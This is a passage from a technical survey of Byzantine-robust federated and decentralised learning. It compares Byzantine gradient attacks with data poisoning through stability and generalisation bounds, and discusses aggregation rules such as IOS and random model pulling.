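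The share of adversarial phones in a given round can also differ from the overall share, since the server usually picks a small random sample of phones each time. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all phones are adversarial, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker, who then makes up 2% of the sample. *RoFL* (2021) similarly argues that random selection from a large pool makes an attacker unlikely to control a large part of every round.

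A low share of malicious participants is plausible only where the server can keep out fake ones. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, distinguish attackers who take over real devices, usually less than 1% of the total, from those who create fake ones, often more than 10%. Large services such as Gboard and Siri have protections against fake devices. A smaller application on somebody else's platform may not, and an attacker can then run many simulated phones on one computer. Mozaffari and colleagues also describe a combined attack, which takes over a few real devices and uses their data to train a generative model. The fake devices then use the model's output to craft more effective malicious updates.

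The table shows how these shares affect λ. The discount is (n − 2f)/(n − f), which comes from the task of estimating an average with the lowest possible κ.

| Adversarial share | Example | Discount on λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Phones with corrupted updates | 0.9999 |
| 0.1% | Phones with corrupted data | 0.999 |
| 1% | Upper end for hijacked real devices | 0.99 |
| 10% | Lower end for fake devices | 0.89 |
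| 20% | One of five hospitals | 0.75 |
| 45% | Nine of 20 participants, as in the experiments | 0.18 |

If the shares of attackers proposed by Shejwalkar and colleagues are right, attackers should have little effect on λ in a large, well-protected phone network, where it should depend almost entirely on differences between users' data. Attackers matter much more when fake participants can join freely.

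Groups of organisations are a separate case because they are small. Shejwalkar and colleagues put them at 2 to 100 participants, and expect few attacks on them because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found that corrupted data had no effect in this setting, even with a plain average. But contracts do not prevent software errors, and one faulty member in a group of five hospitals is 20% of the participants.

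The hospitals cannot know in advance whether the adversarial share will be 0 or 20%, but once they have decided to guard against one attacker, they can choose nearly the same λ in both cases. By Chen and colleagues' formula for the best possible coefficient, a rule that guards against one attacker has a κ of 1/4 if all five hospitals are honest and 1/3 if one is adversarial, which gives discounts of 0.80 and 0.75.

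## How adversarial participants raise the generalisation error

Adversarial participants can also widen the gap between a model's loss on its training records and its loss on new ones. Experiments have long suggested that Byzantine participants harm generalisation more than poisoned data does. Boudou and colleagues list several earlier papers in which test accuracy fell further under Byzantine attacks, such as reversing the sign of a gradient, than under poisoning attacks, such as swapping labels.

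Those experiments do not rule out two explanations, because test accuracy reflects both the optimisation error and the generalisation error, and swapping labels may be a weak form of poisoning. Boudou and colleagues therefore study the generalisation error on its own and compare the worst attacks of each kind.

### Two training runs that differ in one record

Uniform stability bounds the generalisation error by the effect of replacing one honest record. Boudou and colleagues measure that effect with a method adapted from Hardt and colleagues. They compare two training runs that start from the same model but use honest datasets differing in a single record. The distance between the two models after t rounds is δₜ, so δ₀ = 0.

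We assume that the loss on every record is convex and L-smooth, that its gradient has norm at most C, and that the step size γ is at most 1/L. The losses of the two final models on any record then differ by at most C times δ_T. The remaining step is to find how fast the two runs move apart.

Take first a server that averages the honest gradients exactly. The two models differ, so their gradients differ too, but a gradient step on a smooth convex loss never pushes two models further apart. In one dimension, the model further to the right has the larger slope, so it moves further to the left. Only the replaced record can separate the runs. It is one of (n − f)m honest records, and swapping one gradient of length at most C for another changes the average by at most 2C/((n − f)m). Hence

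δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + 2γC/((n − f)m).

Adding this up over T rounds and multiplying by C gives a stability of 2γC²T/((n − f)m), the bound that Hardt and colleagues proved for ordinary training. The same bound holds on average if each participant uses one random record per round, because the participant then draws the replaced record once in m rounds, but that record has m times the influence when drawn.

With Byzantine participants, the server uses the output of a robust rule instead of the honest average. In either run, this output lies within √κ·C of the honest average, because κ times the honest vectors' largest variance bounds the squared error, and that variance is at most C². (Here κ is the coefficient in the stricter, spectral sense.) The two errors may point in opposite directions, so they can add 2γ√κ·C to the distance in every round:

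δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + 2γC/((n − f)m) + 2γ√κ·C.

The stability is therefore at most

2γC²T(√κ + 1/((n − f)m)).

If the loss on every record is also strongly convex with curvature at least μ, each step shrinks the existing distance by a factor of 1 − γμ. Old differences fade, and the sum over rounds stays below a limit that does not depend on T:

(2C²/μ)(√κ + 1/((n − f)m)).

Suppose each of the five hospitals has 1,000 images and one hospital is Byzantine. The term for the replaced record is 1/4,000. The adversarial term √κ is at least √(1/3), or about 0.58, which is over 2,000 times as large. It also does not depend on m, so collecting more images does not reduce it.

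The proof may overestimate this term, because it allows the honest gradients to differ as much as their maximum length, C, permits. Boudou and colleagues show that the heterogeneity bound G can replace C in that step. With exact gradients, the adversarial part becomes 2γCT√κ·G, which is small when the hospitals have similar data. With single-record gradients, √(G² + σ²) replaces G, where σ² bounds the gradient noise. They keep C in their main results because G can be as large as C in the worst case.

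### An attack that reacts to one record

The upper bound is derived by assuming that attackers can push the two runs apart in every round. To show that this can happen, Boudou and colleagues construct an attack on smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging, which averages the group of n − f vectors whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. The attack is easiest to follow with three hospitals, one of them Byzantine, each sending a single number. The rule then averages the two numbers that are closest together.

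Suppose the loss on a record z is zθ, where z lies between −C and C, so the gradient is z for every model θ. Every record equals C at one honest hospital and −C at the other. The attacker sends 2C, so the closest pair is now C and 2C. The rule therefore discards the honest hospital at −C and returns 1.5C instead of the honest average, 0.

If one of the first hospital's 1,000 records changes from C to 0, the hospital's gradient falls to 0.999C. The attacker, who can read every message, notices the change and sends an enormous number instead. The rule discards that number and averages the two honest gradients, which gives −0.0005C, so the model stays almost where it was. Changing one record out of 2,000 therefore leaves the two models about 1.5γCT apart after T rounds, and their losses on a record z = C differ by about 1.5γC²T.

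For larger groups, Boudou and colleagues split the honest participants into two equal camps at C and −C. If f is at least n/3, the attackers and n − 2f members of one camp make up a full subset of n − f, so the rule can discard the other camp completely. The resulting stability is at least of the order of

γC²T(√(f/(n − 2f)) + 1 + 1/((n − f)m)).

This also holds when training uses one random record at a time, provided T is at least of order m, because the changed record then has a fair chance of being drawn and the attackers keep watching for it.

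In a stronger version of the attack, the Byzantine hospital sends slightly less than 3C in one run and, once it has noticed the change, nearly −3C in the other. The rule returns almost 2C and almost −2C, so the models separate by nearly 4γC per round. The earlier analysis of this rule gave κ ≤ 4f/(n − 2f), which is 4 for three hospitals with one attacker. The adversarial part of the upper bound is then 2γC²T·√4 = 4γC²T, and the attack can get arbitrarily close to it.

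Hiding each hospital's messages from the others would delay this attack by only one round. The attacker could first send an enormous number, which would make the server average the two honest gradients. The attacker could then tell from the next model the server sends out whether the record has changed.

A real attacker has little reason to care about a single record. The construction limits the guarantees possible for this rule, but it does not show that attacks used in practice make models this unstable.

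### Why poisoned data do less harm

A hospital with poisoned data cannot carry out this attack, because it can only send true gradients of norm at most C, computed on a dataset fixed before training.

Boudou and colleagues turn these restrictions into a better bound for smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging. In each round, the rule selects n − f participants in the first run and n − f in the second. The two selections have at least n − 2f participants in common. Those participants' gradients come from smooth convex losses, even if their data are corrupt, so they do not push the models apart. At most f participants in each selection are missing from the other. Their gradients have length at most C, so together they change the average by at most 2Cf/(n − f). Adding the effect of the replaced record gives

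δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + 2γC(f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)),

and the stability is at most

2γC²T(f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)).

The same proof works for any rule that averages n − f of the gradients, however it selects them.

Poisoning can reach this bound. Suppose that two honest hospitals have gradients 0 and −C, and that the poisoned hospital's records give 0.9995C. The rule averages 0 and 0.9995C, because they are slightly closer together than 0 and −C. Changing one of the 1,000 records behind the gradient of 0 can make that gradient −0.001C. It is then closer to −C, so the rule averages those two instead, and its output jumps from about 0.5C to about −0.5C. The runs separate by about γC per round. A Byzantine hospital could separate them by almost four times as much.

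The jump occurred because the rule switched from one subset to another, not because the poisoned hospital reacted to anything. A plain average has no subsets to switch between, and its stability under poisoning is at most 2γC²T/(nm), the same as if everybody were honest. This does not make plain averaging better in general, since arbitrary poisoned data can make its optimisation error as large as the attacker likes. But the comparison shows that robustness makes learning less stable, just as it makes learning less accurate when nobody attacks.

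The robust rule loses a property called co-coercivity. For a smooth convex loss, this property means that when the model's parameters change, the gradient changes in a matching direction and by a limited amount. A robust rule with this property would avoid the f/(n − f) term under poisoning. Boudou and colleagues know of no such rule and leave open whether one can exist.

### How large the gap is

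The table gives the order of the instability that adversarial participants add for convex losses, as a multiple of γC²T. O marks an upper bound, Ω a lower bound, and Θ upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor. The middle row applies when f/n stays below one half by a fixed margin.

| Adversarial participants | Byzantine | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| f below n/3 | O(√(f/(n − f))) | Θ(f/(n − f)) |
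| f from n/3 to clearly below n/2 | Θ(√(f/(n − f))) | Θ(f/(n − f)) |
| f close to n/2 | Ω(√(f/(n − 2f))) | Θ(f/(n − f)) |

The last row has only a lower bound for Byzantine participants because Boudou and colleagues use a coefficient for the aggregation rule that grows too fast, as f approaches n/2, to give a matching upper bound. With the coefficient 4f/(n − 2f), the upper bound there has the same order as the lower bound.

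For f of at least n/3, Boudou and colleagues also prove that a Byzantine attack can make the generalisation error itself larger than any poisoning attack can, by a factor of order

(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)).

This expression grows slowly until f is very close to n/2. With 15 participants, it is 2 when f = 5 and about 3 when f = 7. With 1,000 participants, it is 2.6 when f = 450 and reaches 16 only when f = 499.

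Boudou and colleagues describe the gap as a strictly worse rate, but the middle row of the table does not support this. When f is between n/3 and n/2, f/(n − f) is between 1/2 and 1, so its square root is at most about 1.4 times the ratio itself. In this range, Byzantine participants are therefore worse only by a constant factor. A difference in order has been proven only when nearly half of the participants are adversarial.

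The evidence is also weaker for other kinds of loss. For strongly convex losses, the poisoning bound is

(2C²/μ)(f/(n − 2f) + 1/((n − 2f)m)).

When f/(n − 2f) is above 4, the adversarial term in the poisoning bound is larger than the one in the Byzantine bound. The Byzantine bound also covers poisoning, so comparing the two bounds then shows no gap between the two kinds of attack. Boudou and colleagues do not prove a Byzantine lower bound for this case.

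For neural networks and other non-convex models, they prove upper bounds for training on random records with a step size of at most c/(Lt) in round t. The Byzantine bound is proportional to

(√κ + 1/((n − f)m))^(1/(c+1)),

and the poisoning bound has f/(n − f) in place of √κ. With c = 1, a fourfold difference between these two terms becomes a twofold difference between the bounds. Without lower bounds, however, these results cannot show that the two threats really differ.

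### When fewer than a third are adversarial

Almost every realistic case, including one faulty hospital out of five, falls in the first row of the table. In these cases there are too few attackers to make the rule discard a whole camp. Any subset of n − f participants that contains all the attackers must also contain honest participants from both camps, and if the attackers move too far away, the rule discards them.

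Suppose two of five hospitals honestly send the gradient C, two honestly send −C, and one is Byzantine. The Byzantine hospital can send a value up to just under 5C/3 without the rule discarding it. The rule then averages this value with both gradients at C and one at −C, which gives about 2C/3. For general f below n/3, the same attack moves the output to about 2f/(n − 2f) times C. Boudou and colleagues use this attack to prove a lower bound of order f/(n − 2f), the same order as the poisoning bound. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no attack on this rule can achieve a higher order when participants compute exact gradients.

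Their numerical results suggest that Byzantine participants are still worse in this range, and a small change to the attack confirms it. If the attackers push in opposite directions in the two runs, the separation doubles to about 4f/(n − 2f) times γC per round. Poisoning can separate the runs by at most 2f/(n − f) times γC per round, ignoring a term that vanishes as m grows. When the honest participants can split evenly, the Byzantine attack is therefore at least twice as damaging to stability for every f below n/3. For the five hospitals, the multiple of γC is about 1.33 for the Byzantine attack and at most 0.5 for poisoning.

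The uncertainty is greatest when attackers are rare. With 10 attackers among 1,000 participants, poisoning can add at most 0.02γC²T to the instability. The Byzantine attack just described adds about 0.04γC²T, but the upper bound for Byzantine attacks is 0.40γC²T. If the conjecture is right, the most that a Byzantine attack can add is of the same order as 0.02γC²T and 0.04γC²T, and the difference between poisoning and Byzantine attacks matters much less than the square root in the table suggests.

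### A numerical check

Boudou and colleagues tested their theory with 15 participants holding one record each, five rounds of training, and f from 1 to 7. They set γ and C to 1 and used the linear loss from the constructions above. One honest participant's record was equally likely to be 0 or −1, and the other honest records were fixed. In this setting the generalisation error equals the stability divided by 4(n − f), so they could compute it exactly.

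Under the worst poisoning attack, the measured error closely matched the upper bound, which rises from about 0.03 at f = 1 to 0.15 at f = 5 and 0.31 at f = 7. The Byzantine attack used the most extreme value that the rule would still select, found by numerical search, with its direction chosen according to the uncertain record. The error was clearly larger than under poisoning for every f, and from f = 5 it also exceeded the theoretical lower bound for Byzantine attacks.

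The test confirms that the constructions work and that the constants in the poisoning bound are accurate. But it uses the same data and loss as the proofs, so it provides little evidence about image classifiers. The accuracy gaps in earlier experiments on real datasets are consistent with the theory, though nobody has shown that sensitivity to single records caused them.

### Why the optimisation error shows no such gap

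Farhadkhani and colleagues had proved in 2024 that Byzantine participants raise the optimisation error by no more than poisoned ones do, up to constant factors. They assume that the honest participants' average loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ, and they bound the heterogeneity by ζ². With f poisoned participants, no algorithm in which participants send messages based on their gradients can guarantee an error below the order of

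(f/n)·ζ²/μ.

The earlier example of ten participants shows why. Its attackers reported true gradients, so poisoned data would have been enough. In the other direction, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that the trimmed mean with local momentum attains the same order against f Byzantine participants, as long as f/n stays clearly below one half.

The speed of training is also similar under the two threats. To come within ε of the error floor with poisoned participants, the number of rounds must be at least of order

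((1 + f)/n)·σ²/(με) + (L/μ)·log(Q₀/ε),

where Q₀ is the initial error. Their method needs L/μ times as many rounds in the first term when the participants are Byzantine. They conjecture that this factor is unavoidable for losses that satisfy only the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

"Up to constant factors" allows a large difference here. With 10 adversarial participants among 100, the proof gives a lower bound of about 0.03ζ²/μ under poisoning and an upper bound of about 3.8ζ²/μ under Byzantine attack. The result rules out a difference that grows without limit as the group grows, but a Byzantine attack could still be several times as harmful as poisoning.

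The two errors behave differently because an optimisation proof follows a single run, in which the attackers matter only through the size of the error they add to the server's vector. Allouah and colleagues derived an error floor this way in *Fixing by Mixing*. Assuming that the corrupted vectors are true gradients could not improve the order of that floor, because poisoning alone already forces a floor of order (f/n)G².

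A stability proof has to compare the attackers' messages in two runs. A poisoned participant computes gradients of the same smooth loss in both runs, so similar models lead to similar messages, but a Byzantine participant can send completely different messages even when the two models are almost identical.

### Fresh records and partly poisoned datasets

Farhadkhani and colleagues also assume that every honest participant draws a fresh record from its distribution in each round. Training then minimises the population risk directly, and there is no fixed training set whose loss could differ from it. Boudou and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to participants who collect their data before training and reuse it. They also set aside a broader claim in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), because it concerns plain averaging, which protects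 against neither data poisoning nor Byzantine gradient attacks.

Fresh records are a reasonable assumption for a phone keyboard, where people type new text every day. A hospital with 1,000 archived images that uses one per round would run out after 1,000 rounds. If training stopped there, the guarantee by Farhadkhani and colleagues would cover the population risk without a stability bound, because each image would have been used only once. When L/μ is modest, the total error would then have the same order under both threats. A difference in stability therefore does not always lead to a difference in performance on new patients, although hospitals with few images will usually want to use each one many times.

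In a separate analysis with fixed datasets, Farhadkhani and colleagues ask what happens if every honest participant also has b corrupt records among its m. Each participant can protect itself by applying a trimmed mean to the gradients of its own records, and the server then applies another to what the participants send. The best achievable optimisation error is of order

(f/n)·ζ²/μ + (b/m)·σ²/μ,

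where σ² bounds the variance of the gradients within one participant's data.

They conclude that a few completely poisoned datasets do more harm in practice than the same number of corrupt records spread across all participants, because participants' data often differ greatly. The formula supports this only when ζ² is larger than σ². In the earlier simulation of estimating an average, records within one participant had a variance of 225, while the participants' averages had a variance of about 15, so spreading the corrupt records would be about 15 times as harmful as concentrating them, constants aside. A hospital network should therefore not assume that scattered labelling errors are harmless just because no hospital is badly affected.

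### Proofs of correct computation

If poisoned data do less harm than Byzantine behaviour, forcing every participant to compute its updates honestly would help. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement to another without revealing anything else. Before training, each hospital would publish a commitment to its dataset, which hides the records but prevents the hospital from changing them later. In every round, it would prove that its records lie in the permitted range and that its update is the correct gradient on those records. The server would reject any update without a valid proof.

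An attacker could then still choose bad records before training, but it could not send 3C or change its data in response to another hospital's message. This would reduce Byzantine behaviour to data poisoning and, for the five hospitals, lower the worst instability from at least 1.33γC²T to about 0.5γC²T. If participants use random batches, the proof must also cover the random choice of records. Otherwise an attacker could commit to a varied dataset and pick whichever record suited it in each round.

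Boudou and colleagues did not build such a system, and their argument does not address the overhead of the proofs for a large network. The proofs would leave the order of the optimisation error unchanged, because poisoned data can produce the same adversarial floor. The server would still need a robust aggregation rule.

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server proves that it compared the updates, excluded the inconsistent ones and combined the rest correctly. The proofs reveal neither the individual updates nor how many the server rejected, which gives attackers less information for adjusting their next attempt. But the proofs don't cover the participants' training, so a Byzantine participant can still send any vector.

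A simpler possible remedy, which Boudou and colleagues also mention, is to limit the length of the server's combined vector. If the limit is C, the two runs can separate by at most 2γC per round, whatever the attackers send. The worst Byzantine attack is then at most about twice as damaging to stability as the worst poisoning attack when f is at least n/3, and the two are almost equally damaging when f is near n/2. The limit cannot make the server's estimate worse, because the honest average is never longer than C. However, the server has to know C, and for a neural network there may be no useful value that holds for every model. Both remedies also assume training without privacy noise, whose effect on stability *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) analyses separately.

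## Learning without a central server

Most of the results so far rely on a server that every participant trusts. Peer-to-peer training has no server, so each participant keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges models directly with its neighbours (the participants it has a communication link to). This avoids the bottleneck of sending every message through one machine, but the honest participants' models can drift apart, which makes attacks easier.

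In each round, an honest participant takes a gradient step on its own data, sends the resulting model to its neighbours, and combines the models it receives with its own. If nobody attacks, a weighted average is enough. A Byzantine neighbour can set that average to any value, just as it could with a server, and it can send a different model to each neighbour. Its influence also reaches participants it has no link to, because its honest neighbours pass on their corrupted models. Every honest participant therefore uses a robust aggregation rule. The honest participants must also form a connected network among themselves, since attackers could otherwise block communication between two honest groups.

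### Rules that fail without a server

*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) shows that many aggregation rules designed for a server fail to bring the participants' models together, even without attackers. Suppose six honest hospitals form two groups of three. All the hospitals in a group are neighbours, and a single link joins the two groups. The models in the first group are at 0 and those in the second at 1, and each hospital takes the median of its own model and its neighbours' models. The first group's hospital with the outside link sees three 0s and one 1, so its model stays at 0. A plain average would slowly bring the groups together.

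Wu and colleagues simulated 10 honest and 2 Byzantine participants with unequal data. Each pair was linked with probability 0.7, and the Byzantine participants used a sign-flipping attack. The median, the geometric median and Krum all performed poorly. Wu and colleagues' own rule, iterative outlier scissor (IOS), gave the highest accuracy and little disagreement.

Under IOS, a participant takes a weighted average of its own model and those it has received, then discards the received model furthest from that average. It repeats this with the remaining models until the number discarded equals its estimate of how many neighbours are Byzantine, and returns the weighted average of the rest.

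Suppose five hospitals, one of them an attacker, all have links to one another. Each honest hospital discards the received model furthest from the average of all five, then averages the other four, including its own. The honest models are at 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker sends 0.7 to everyone, so the average of all five is 0.94. The hospital at 1.2 keeps its own model, so it discards 0.7 and gets 1.0. The other three discard 1.2 and get 0.875. The honest models are now closer together, but their average has dropped from 1.0 to about 0.91.

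### Contraction and skewness

To compare rules on a network, Wu and colleagues ask how closely each honest participant's output matches a weighted average of honest models only,

x̂ᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the sum runs over participant i and its honest neighbours, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Participant i cannot compute x̂ᵢ because it does not know who is honest. The contraction constant ρ limits how far the rule's output Fᵢ can be from it, whatever the attackers send:

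‖Fᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖ ≤ ρ · max ‖xⱼ − x̂ᵢ‖, with the maximum over the same models.

The skewness χ measures how unequally the honest participants count. Let sⱼ be the total weight that participant j receives from all honest participants, including itself. Then

χ² = (1/(n − f)) Σ (sⱼ − 1)², with the sum over the honest participants.

Skewness can arise without any attack. Suppose there are four honest hospitals, and the only links are between a central hospital and each of the other three. If each hospital takes a plain average over itself and its neighbours, the central hospital receives a total weight of 1/4 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.75 and each of the others receives 0.75, so χ is about 0.43. Over many rounds, the central hospital's data count twice as much as any other hospital's. Giving every link a weight of 1/4 in both directions, and letting each outer hospital keep 3/4 for its own model, makes all the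 totals 1 and reduces χ to zero.

A rule has no unique ρ, because the value depends on the weights the analyst chooses for the comparison. Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) note this in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* and do not try to find the best weights.

### How both numbers enter both errors

Ye and Ling bound the generalisation error of the average of the honest participants' models. The proof follows two training runs that differ in one record, as with a server, but the aggregation error in each run is now at most ρ times the disagreement among honest models. If honest gradients have length at most C and the loss is strongly convex, the generalisation error is at most

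2C²/(μ(n − f)m) + 4c₁ρ(n − f)C²/μ + 2c₁χ√(n − f)·C²/μ,

plus a term that vanishes as training continues and is absent when χ = 0. The constant c₁ is at least 2. The table gives the orders for all three kinds of loss, with step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t.

| Loss | From finite samples | From ρ | From χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | C²/(μ(n − f)m) | ρ(n − f)C²/μ | χ√(n − f)·C²/μ + C²L·log T/(μ²T) |
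| Convex | C²·log T/((n − f)m) | ρ(n − f)C²·log T | χ√(n − f)·C²·log T + C²L |
| Non-convex | C²T/(L(n − f)m) | ρ(n − f)C²T/L | χ√(n − f)·C²T/L + C²T/L |

More records per participant shrink only the first column. Whether the other terms are real or come from the proof is a separate question.

The optimisation error has a floor that depends on the same two numbers. For strongly convex losses and long training, it is of order

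ρ²(n − f)C²/μ + χ²C²/μ.

A rule that deviates less from honest averages, or weights honest participants more equally, therefore improves both guarantees. The optimisation floor falls faster because it contains the squares of ρ and χ. For a fully connected network with IOS, Ye and Ling take ρ = f/(n − f) and χ = 0. The adversarial part of the generalisation bound is then proportional to f, regardless of the number of honest participants, while the optimisation floor is proportional to f²/(n − f). With two attackers, increasing the number of honest participants from 8 to 98 leaves the adversarial part of the generalisation bound at 2 and lowers the optimisation floor from 0.5 to 0.04, in units of C²/μ and ignoring constants.

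That value of ρ is too low to hold exactly. In the example of five hospitals, it would be 0.25. But three hospitals ended up 0.125 from the honest average when the furthest honest model was only 0.2 from it, so the ratio was 0.625. The value of ρ still has the right order when there are few attackers.

The theorems also require ρ to be below r/(8√(n − f)). Here r is the mixing rate, the share of the squared disagreement that one round of weighted averaging is guaranteed to remove, which is at most 1. Even with Ye and Ling's lower value for ρ, a fully connected network needs more than 64f² honest participants to meet this condition, or more than 64 for one attacker and more than 256 for two. The bounds therefore do not cover a group of five hospitals.

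### Why the shape of the network matters

Without attackers, participants can choose weights that make χ zero, and a plain weighted average has ρ = 0. Only the first column of the table remains, so a ring and a fully connected network have the same bound. Mixing with balanced weights does not change the average of all the models and cannot push the two runs further apart. The number of rounds a changed record's effect takes to spread therefore makes little difference to the proof.

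The share of bad models that a participant combines depends on its place in the network. If two of ten participants are Byzantine and all are connected to each other, each honest participant combines ten models, including its own, and two of them are bad. In a ring, each participant combines only its own model and those of its two neighbours. If both neighbours of an honest participant are Byzantine, two of its three models are bad, and no aggregation rule can protect it.

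Part of this contrast comes from assuming that no gradient is longer than C. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025) drops that assumption for strongly convex losses and finds that the network's shape matters even without attackers. Its effect is through a factor proportional to (1 − r)/r³, which is 0 for a fully connected network and about 56 for a ring of ten with equal weights. Unlike the effect of ρ and χ, this effect fades with more data and longer training.

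### Experiments with ten participants

Ye and Ling trained models with 10 participants, 2 of them Byzantine, on a random network where each pair of participants had a link with probability 0.7. They distributed the data evenly and at random. The three tasks were logistic regression on MNIST with a penalty that makes the loss strongly convex, the same regression without the penalty, and a deep neural network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10.

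The experiments compared IOS with the trimmed mean and self-centred clipping. With clipping, a participant keeps every model it receives but limits how far each can be from its own. The attackers sent random noise, copied an honest participant's models, reversed the sign of the honest neighbours' average, or shifted that average by a multiple of the standard deviation in each coordinate. The last attack is known as "a little is enough", because a small shift is hard to tell from honest variation.

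With the penalty, the generalisation error fluctuated but did not grow over time. Without it, the error grew during training, and grew faster when there were attackers. This agrees with the first two rows of the table. IOS did best in the regression with the penalty. In the regression without the penalty, sign reversal made the other two rules unstable. On CIFAR-10, sign reversal gave those two rules very large generalisation errors and low accuracy from the start. Under "a little is enough", the generalisation error and accuracy of both IOS and the trimmed mean were unstable on CIFAR-10.

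In a further test, Ye and Ling fixed the number of attackers at two and gave each participant 1,000 records in a fully connected network with IOS. The generalisation error fell as more honest participants joined. They take this as confirmation of their bound for convex losses, but the bound itself would barely fall. In units of C²·log T, its adversarial part is at least 16, and its sampling part is 0.00025 with eight honest participants. Only the sampling part shrinks as more join, so adding honest participants beyond eight would lower the bound by less than 0.002%.

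### When the participants' data differ

The 2025 analysis by Ye and colleagues replaces C with the gradient noise σ² and the heterogeneity G². It also replaces uniform stability with an average over which record changes, which reflects differences between participants better than the worst case does. Attackers then add a term of order

(4ρ²(n − f) + χ²)(σ² + G²)

to both errors, so they do more harm when honest participants' data differ more. If ρ = f/(n − f), the first factor is 4f²/(n − f) and falls as honest participants join, which fits the earlier test better than the 2024 bound does. The analysis assumes that some model has a population risk of zero, and the condition on ρ is as strict as before.

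In their experiments, again with 2 attackers among 10 participants, more unequal data increased the generalisation error on MNIST under all three rules. It also increased the error that attackers added.

Ye and colleagues also examine when participants should cooperate. A participant who trains alone avoids the attackers, but its generalisation error includes the mismatch Φ between its own distribution and the group's. They recommend cooperation when Φ is large and local data are scarce. The earlier analysis of the collaboration level λ led to nearly the opposite conclusion, that a large Φ is a reason to learn alone. The conclusions differ because Ye and colleagues want a model that works for the whole group, whereas the earlier analysis was for a participant who cared only about its own distribution. For example, a children's hospital needs the others' data if it wants to diagnose adults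 as well, but may not need them if it treats only children.

Their experiment supports cooperation for the first goal. When the MNIST digits were divided extremely unequally among participants, a participant who trained alone had a much larger generalisation error than the group did under attack. This is unsurprising, since the lone participant had seen only a few of the digits it had to recognise.

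### An objection to the contraction constant

Boudou and colleagues object that measuring robustness with the contraction constant makes the bounds depend more than necessary on the number of parameters or honest participants. The contraction constant compares a rule's error with the largest distance among honest models, whereas the robustness coefficient κ compares it with their variance. If 99 honest models are at 0 and one is at 10, the largest distance from their average is 9.9, but the standard deviation is about 1. One unusual participant can therefore make the permitted error about ten times larger under the contraction constant than under κ.

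The difference grows with the number of participants. If a tenth of them are adversarial, the factor 4f²/(n − f) is 4.4 for 100 participants and 44 for 1,000, while the best possible κ is 0.125 in both cases. Ye and Ling's proof loosens the bound further by replacing the largest distance with the sum of all the distances. For ten participants with two attackers and a strongly convex loss, their adversarial term is at least 16C²/μ. The corresponding bound with a server and smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging is about 2.3C²/μ. Both are uninformative here, because under these assumptions no loss can exceed its minimum by more than C²/(2μ).

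### Pulling models from random participants

A fixed network can leave a participant with the same adversarial neighbours in every round. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, avoid this by having each honest participant request models from s randomly chosen others in each round. The participant combines these models with its own using a robust rule, and trains with local momentum. Because participants pull models rather than push them, an attacker can send a model only to participants that request one from it.

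With 100 participants, 10 of them Byzantine, and s = 15, a participant meets about 1.5 attackers per round on average. Over 200 rounds, the 90 honest participants make 18,000 draws, and some will include many more attackers than average. The probability that a single draw includes 8 or more is about 1.5 in a million, so there is a roughly 97% chance that no draw in the run includes more than 7. Each participant also counts its own model, for 16 in total, so the worst share to guard against is 7/16, or 44%, although only 10% of participants are adversarial. El Mrini and colleagues call this the effective adversarial fraction. With more than 10 attackers, it would exceed one half and robust aggregation would fail.

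The method works better in large networks, because the worst draw depends mainly on s and the share of attackers, not on the size of the network. In a simulation with 100,000 participants, a tenth of them attackers, s = 30 was enough to keep an honest majority in every draw for 200 rounds. Methods for fixed networks would need more than 20,000 neighbours per participant. El Mrini and colleagues prove that s needs to grow only in proportion to log n, but at 95% confidence their formula gives over 600 models per round in this example, far more than the simulation needed. They therefore choose s by calculating the distribution of attackers directly.

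If b is the largest number of attackers in any draw, the floor in the squared gradient is of order

((b + 1)/(s + 1))·G².

The gradient noise does not appear, thanks to momentum. Honest participants draw fresh records in every round, so the result applies directly to the population risk. However, the result requires κ + 1/(s + 1 − b) to be below 1/6. Since κ is at least b/(s + 1 − 2b), the effective share must be below one eighth.

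In experiments on the example with 100 participants, the method reached very high accuracy on MNIST, even though the attackers saw which models each participant had pulled and sent each participant a different model. On CIFAR-10, with 3 attackers among 20 participants, s = 6 gave an effective share of 43% and an accuracy of close to 75%, about as good as when all participants exchanged models with each other. Random pulling also beat methods for fixed networks that used the same number of messages, especially when there were few links, and the worst-performing participant consistently did better. These comparisons assume that any participant can reach any other equally easily. Hospitals that may exchange models only with certain partners would still need a method for fixed networks.

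## Training length, sample size and the limits of stability bounds

For convex losses, the stability bound under attack grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, while the vanishing part of the optimisation error shrinks. Longer training fits the honest data better but weakens the guarantee for new data. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at some intermediate number of rounds.

### How long to train

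The calculation of that length below is not a published result. It just adds two known bounds. Let D be the distance from the starting model to θₛ, the best fit to the honest training data. With exact gradients and a step size γ of at most 1/L, gradient descent on a smooth convex loss has an optimisation error of at most D²/(2γT) when nobody attacks. Write s = √κ + 1/((n − f)m), so that the stability bound is 2γC²T·s. Leaving the adversarial floor aside for now, the sum is

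D²/(2γT) + 2γC²T·s.

It depends on γ and T only through their product γT. The minimum is at γT = D/(2C√s), where both terms equal DC√s and the sum is

2DC√s.

An untrained model has a training loss at most DC above the minimum, because no gradient is longer than C, and its expected generalisation error is zero, because it does not depend on the data. A guarantee close to DC is therefore hardly better than the one for an untrained model. The table gives results for 10,000 honest records in total, using the lowest possible κ for Byzantine participants and the bound for smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging for poisoned ones.

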